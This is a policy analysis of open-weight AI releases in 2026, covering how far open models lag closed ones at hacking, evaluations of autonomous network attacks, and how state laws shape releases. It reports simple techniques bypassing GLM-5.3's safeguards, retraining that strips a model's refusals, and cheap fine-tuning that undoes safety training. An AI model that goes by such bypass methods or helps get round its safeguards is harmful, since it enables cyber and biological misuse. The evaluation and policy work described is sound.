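People can train away a model's refusals, as they did with Llama 2, but evaluators of newer open models often haven't needed to. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, but this barely interfered with the tests. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

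Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to hosted models, so it has an interest in that comparison. But government evaluators saw something similar in another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

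Withholding a model can also give defenders time, even if another developer later publishes one just as capable. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks on software without human help, and offered it only to trusted defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In late August Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which performed similarly. It built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026). Defenders therefore had a head start of four to five months.

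Z.ai created a much shorter delay itself. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the meantime, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their models most capable of such attacks. (It also gives GLM-5.3's licence as MIT, whereas Kanerika lists custom terms.)

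Extra time helps only if defenders use it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test of GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and compromised six recent Firefox releases, using about $1,000 of computing. Software makers can deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, but they need time to change how they work.

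Lawfare instead concludes from the spread of these abilities that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle", and recommends that governments put more effort into securing their own and private companies' systems. That is good advice whether or not developers publish weights. But securing those systems will take time, so a delay would still have some value.

### How long the delay lasts

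Evaluators estimate an open model's lag by finding the first closed model that did as well and counting the time between their releases. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks, which ranged from those suited to people with little security knowledge to those requiring ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

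Other estimates of how far open-weight models lag range from three to eight months. CAISI has compared several Chinese models with American ones. The research group Epoch AI tracks general ability and measures hacking separately, as Barry describes in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index of general ability and looked separately at the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, which came out on 1 December.

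| Source | Open model | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |
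| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General ability | 177 days |

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *how far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of eight to ten months where the questions are private, but only four to six where they are public. This may be because some developers' training data include the public questions. The lag also depends on the subject tested. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's general ability resembled that of a closed model from December 2025, but its hacking ability resembled that of one from February 2026.

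Open models that lag behind closed ones by a steady amount still become more dangerous as the closed ones improve. In their joint test, UK AISI and CAISI had models attack a simulated company network, a task of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and Kimi K3 step 17, while the best American closed models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker, so the result is stronger evidence of a threat to small, poorly protected organisations than to well-defended ones.

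Moonshot published the weights of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched a closed Anthropic model from June on three new networks with stronger security. AISI concluded that open models still lagged closed ones by roughly the same amount, but that the hacking ability available to everyone had risen.

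### What a release adds to what is already public

Withholding a model prevents misuse only to the extent that the model is more useful to an attacker than the best one still available. OpenAI tried to measure that difference in detailed tests of gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI simulated an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. Its researchers retrained its open-weight model to stop refusing requests and then to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Overall, the retrained model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

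SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run further tests, in which the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than an open DeepSeek model that could browse the web. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that another open model already matched or came close to gpt-oss-120b's scores on most biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to what open models could do in biology, and the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model.

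OpenAI was judging its own product, which is a reason for caution. But the comparison made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was, because the researchers did not give rival open models the same hostile retraining and so probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. The researchers could also use only the retraining methods of 2025, and OpenAI cannot withdraw the released copies if someone later finds a better method.

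A developer that measures only the added risk can also find each release acceptable while the total risk keeps growing, because each new open model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last. Small increases can add up quickly. Among the models in the joint test, the best open model's average progress on the simulated attack rose from step 11 to step 17 between June and July 2026. A fixed limit on dangerous abilities, like OpenAI's "High" level, avoids this problem because it does not change when a rival releases a model.

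Still, one developer's restraint often delays attackers only briefly. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3's weights private in late July, attackers would have had to use GLM-5.2 for about another month, until Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in late August. CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open model at hacking. The delay would have been longer if both companies had stopped publishing weights, but both are Chinese, and an American state has little practical power over either.

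A state can influence American developers more easily than foreign ones, but withholding American models may make no difference to attackers. Amazon's Ergo scored 323 on Raschka's index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released four weeks earlier, scored 337. If a state law had led Amazon to withhold Ergo, an attacker could have used the stronger Kimi model instead, unless Ergo was better at some dangerous task that a general index does not capture.

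Withholding a model can keep new capabilities from attackers when no open model is as capable. If Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.3 was ahead of every Chinese model in September, as Alexandr Wang believed, then attackers had no equal open model, and Meta's decision to wait denied them new capabilities at least until Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared. The argument that people will simply use a foreign model is therefore weakest for the American models that are most dangerous to release, those ahead of every public alternative.

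None of these tests measures actual harm. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published its weights. That is mildly reassuring, but a month is a short time, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. Özcan and colleagues warned in 2025 that the absence of catastrophic misuse was not evidence of safety, because models were improving so fast.

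### The trial with 153 novices

An AI model can do the work in a hacking test itself because the test takes place on a computer, but someone trying to make a biological weapon also needs practical laboratory skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners acquire that skill.

The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to have access to leading AI models and the internet and 76 to have only the internet. Everyone worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

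| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the one for growing cells came close. People with AI models also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

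So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. Given the internet group's observed success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

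The trial used only closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety filters turned off, so its results give a rough idea of how much help someone might get from an equally capable open model without working safeguards. In mid-2025, those results were a reason to think that releasing such a model would not make many beginners competent virologists.

It is a much weaker reason now. By Raschka's measure, the best open model in December 2026 matched a closed model from that September, which was more than a year newer than most of the models in the trial. The trial's models often gave participants wrong information for one of the harder tasks, and newer models may not. People have also become more practised at using AI. The trial did not include trained biologists, who can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions. Hong and colleagues advise against treating their result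 as a worst-case estimate.

### Why withholding weights might hurt

Some safety research requires access to a model's weights because researchers need to look inside the model or retrain it. AISI says this is true of some of its model transparency team's work. Open weights also let outsiders run tests that a host might block. A host's monitoring system can't distinguish a criminal's request for an attack on Firefox from a researcher's, so Ament and colleagues might have needed the developer's permission to run their experiment on a closed model.

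Developers could meet part of this need by giving selected researchers controlled access. Researchers can measure dangerous abilities without public weights. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights, although Moonshot's hosting setup limited which tests they could run. Controlled access also lets the developer choose who examines its model, and a government institute is more likely to get access than a doctoral student whose findings might embarrass the company.

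Discouraging open release could also concentrate power in the few companies that host the best models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research showing that only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the specialised chips that AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%. A country that cannot train its own model can still download an open one and run it without sending its citizens' data abroad.

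Open models are often cheaper too. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. Low prices help attackers as much as they help small companies check their own software.

Open release spreads the use of AI more than the ability to build it. Most companies that publish large models are rich, and they can stop publishing them, as Meta did for a few months in 2026. Most of the benefit that Gomes describes also comes from models small enough to run on ordinary servers. A law that discouraged the release of only the most dangerous models would still leave hospitals and ministries with many models to choose from.

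A third worry is that people will switch to open models from developers beyond a state's practical reach. Chinese models are already popular. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 96 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, according to Chae and colleagues. That figure counts models, not downloads, so it doesn't show what share of users chose a Chinese model. It also leaves out other Chinese developers.

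Users do not always switch to the strongest model available. CAISI called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025. A month later, it had only a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. The popularity of gpt-oss suggests that many people will use an American open model if a good one exists. If American developers stopped releasing open models, some of these users would presumably pay for a hosted model, and others would download a Chinese one.

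If people switched from American open models to foreign ones built with less care, the effect on safety would depend on the user. A determined attacker can strip the safeguards from any open model, so the original developer's care makes little difference in that case. It does more to protect ordinary users, who run the model as released. A state would also lose the safety and incident reports that an American developer would have given it.

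### Testing *The Open-Weight Paradox*

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that if governments restrict open weights without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to unofficial channels and foreign providers, where nobody can monitor what they do. The restriction would then reduce oversight without reducing risk in proportion.

The evidence for this comes from other kinds of restriction. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of export-controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The case shows that some buyers will break the law to get something valuable, but chips are physical goods that already exist in large numbers. Nobody can smuggle a copy of a model's unpublished weights unless someone steals one first.

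Gomes also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned public AI tools. Those tools were easy to access on the open internet. The survey supports the prediction that people will switch when they can easily download an equally good model, but it is weak evidence of what they would do if no such model existed.

Gomes's aim of keeping AI use where someone can audit it also complicates the comparison with open weights. Outsiders already can't monitor a downloaded model running on a private computer, so moving its user to a hosted service would increase oversight. Gomes largely accepts this, writing that restriction combined with monitored cloud services and subsidised access would keep more activity where auditing is feasible, though not the activity of people determined to evade oversight.

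Gomes also argues that restricting open weights misses the real weakness, because people can undo a closed model's safety training too if its developer lets customers retrain it. Researchers did this to an OpenAI model in 2024 for less than $0.20. But a company hosting the model can inspect the data customers submit, test the retrained model and close accounts, and it can't do any of this once people have downloaded the weights.

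Gomes proposes building controls into the chips that run AI, overseen by an international body loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Gomes acknowledges that older chips without such controls would remain in use for years. A state legislature could not set up this system alone. For states, the argument establishes only that a restriction in one place cannot contain models that developers elsewhere publish.

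### Which releases each kind of law discourages

Discouraging open release improves safety only if it stops releases that would have added to the danger. If a law mostly stops harmless releases, the public loses useful models and the safety research that depends on them. The table gives the likely effect of each kind of rule on developers it can reach in practice, based on prediction rather than documented effects.

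| Kind of rule | Dangerous releases | Harmless releases |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases (SB 1047, the first RAISE Act) | Would probably stop some | Might stop some very large models whose developers feared a court's judgement |
| Safety reports and incident reports (SB 53, the amended RAISE Act, Illinois's act) | Weak deterrent, mainly through publicity | Little effect |
| Emergency power to block a release (the federal FRONTIER Act) | Could stop them if officials act before publication | Little effect if officials judge the risk well |
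| Liability that depends on intent (Texas's TRAIGA) | Little effect unless the developer means harm | Little effect |
| Hidden marks on AI media (California's AI Transparency Act) | Little effect on developers who ignore the act | Could stop some hobbyists and small developers |
| Consent for biometric data (Illinois's BIPA) | Depends on the training data, not the danger | Could stop voice and face models of any kind |

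Frontier laws are better targeted than the others, because very large models are more likely to be dangerous and hobbyists don't train them. But the amount of computing used in training is an imprecise measure of danger. GLM-5.3, the most capable open model at hacking in September 2026, has 320 billion parameters. Even if it used all of them for every token, it would reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations only after training on about 52 trillion tokens, by the rule of thumb used earlier. Reinforcement learning would also count toward the threshold, but the model may still have fallen outside all three state laws.

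A rule based on what a model can do would be more precise. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss show that a large developer can check a model for dangerous abilities, including those an attacker might add, before releasing its weights. Özcan and colleagues want developers to release models in tiers based on demonstrated safety, so a model with worrying results might go to vetted users first. Tests as thorough as OpenAI's require computing power and expertise that small developers lack, so a state that required them of every developer would stop many harmless releases.

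The disclosure laws may still deter a dangerous release. If a large developer's assessment of catastrophic risk is alarming, the company has to publish the result, understate the risk and face a possible penalty for a misleading statement, or hold the model back. This deterrent works only if the developer tests honestly, since SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the tests.

If the possible penalty under California's rules on AI media deters a student from sharing a modified image model, nobody is safer, because someone who wants to make a fake can use one of the many models already public. People who read the law and worry about breaking it are the most likely to be deterred, and also the most likely to have left on the marks that identify images as AI-generated.

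Biometric law can likewise discourage the release of helpful voice models while allowing harmful ones. A developer that got written consent from every speaker could publish a voice cloner without breaching BIPA's consent rules, however useful the cloner was to fraudsters. But a developer could be sued over a model that transcribes speech for people with disabilities if it trained the model on Illinois recordings without consent. Protecting the people in the recordings is a good reason to have the law, but any reduction in voice fraud would be a side effect.
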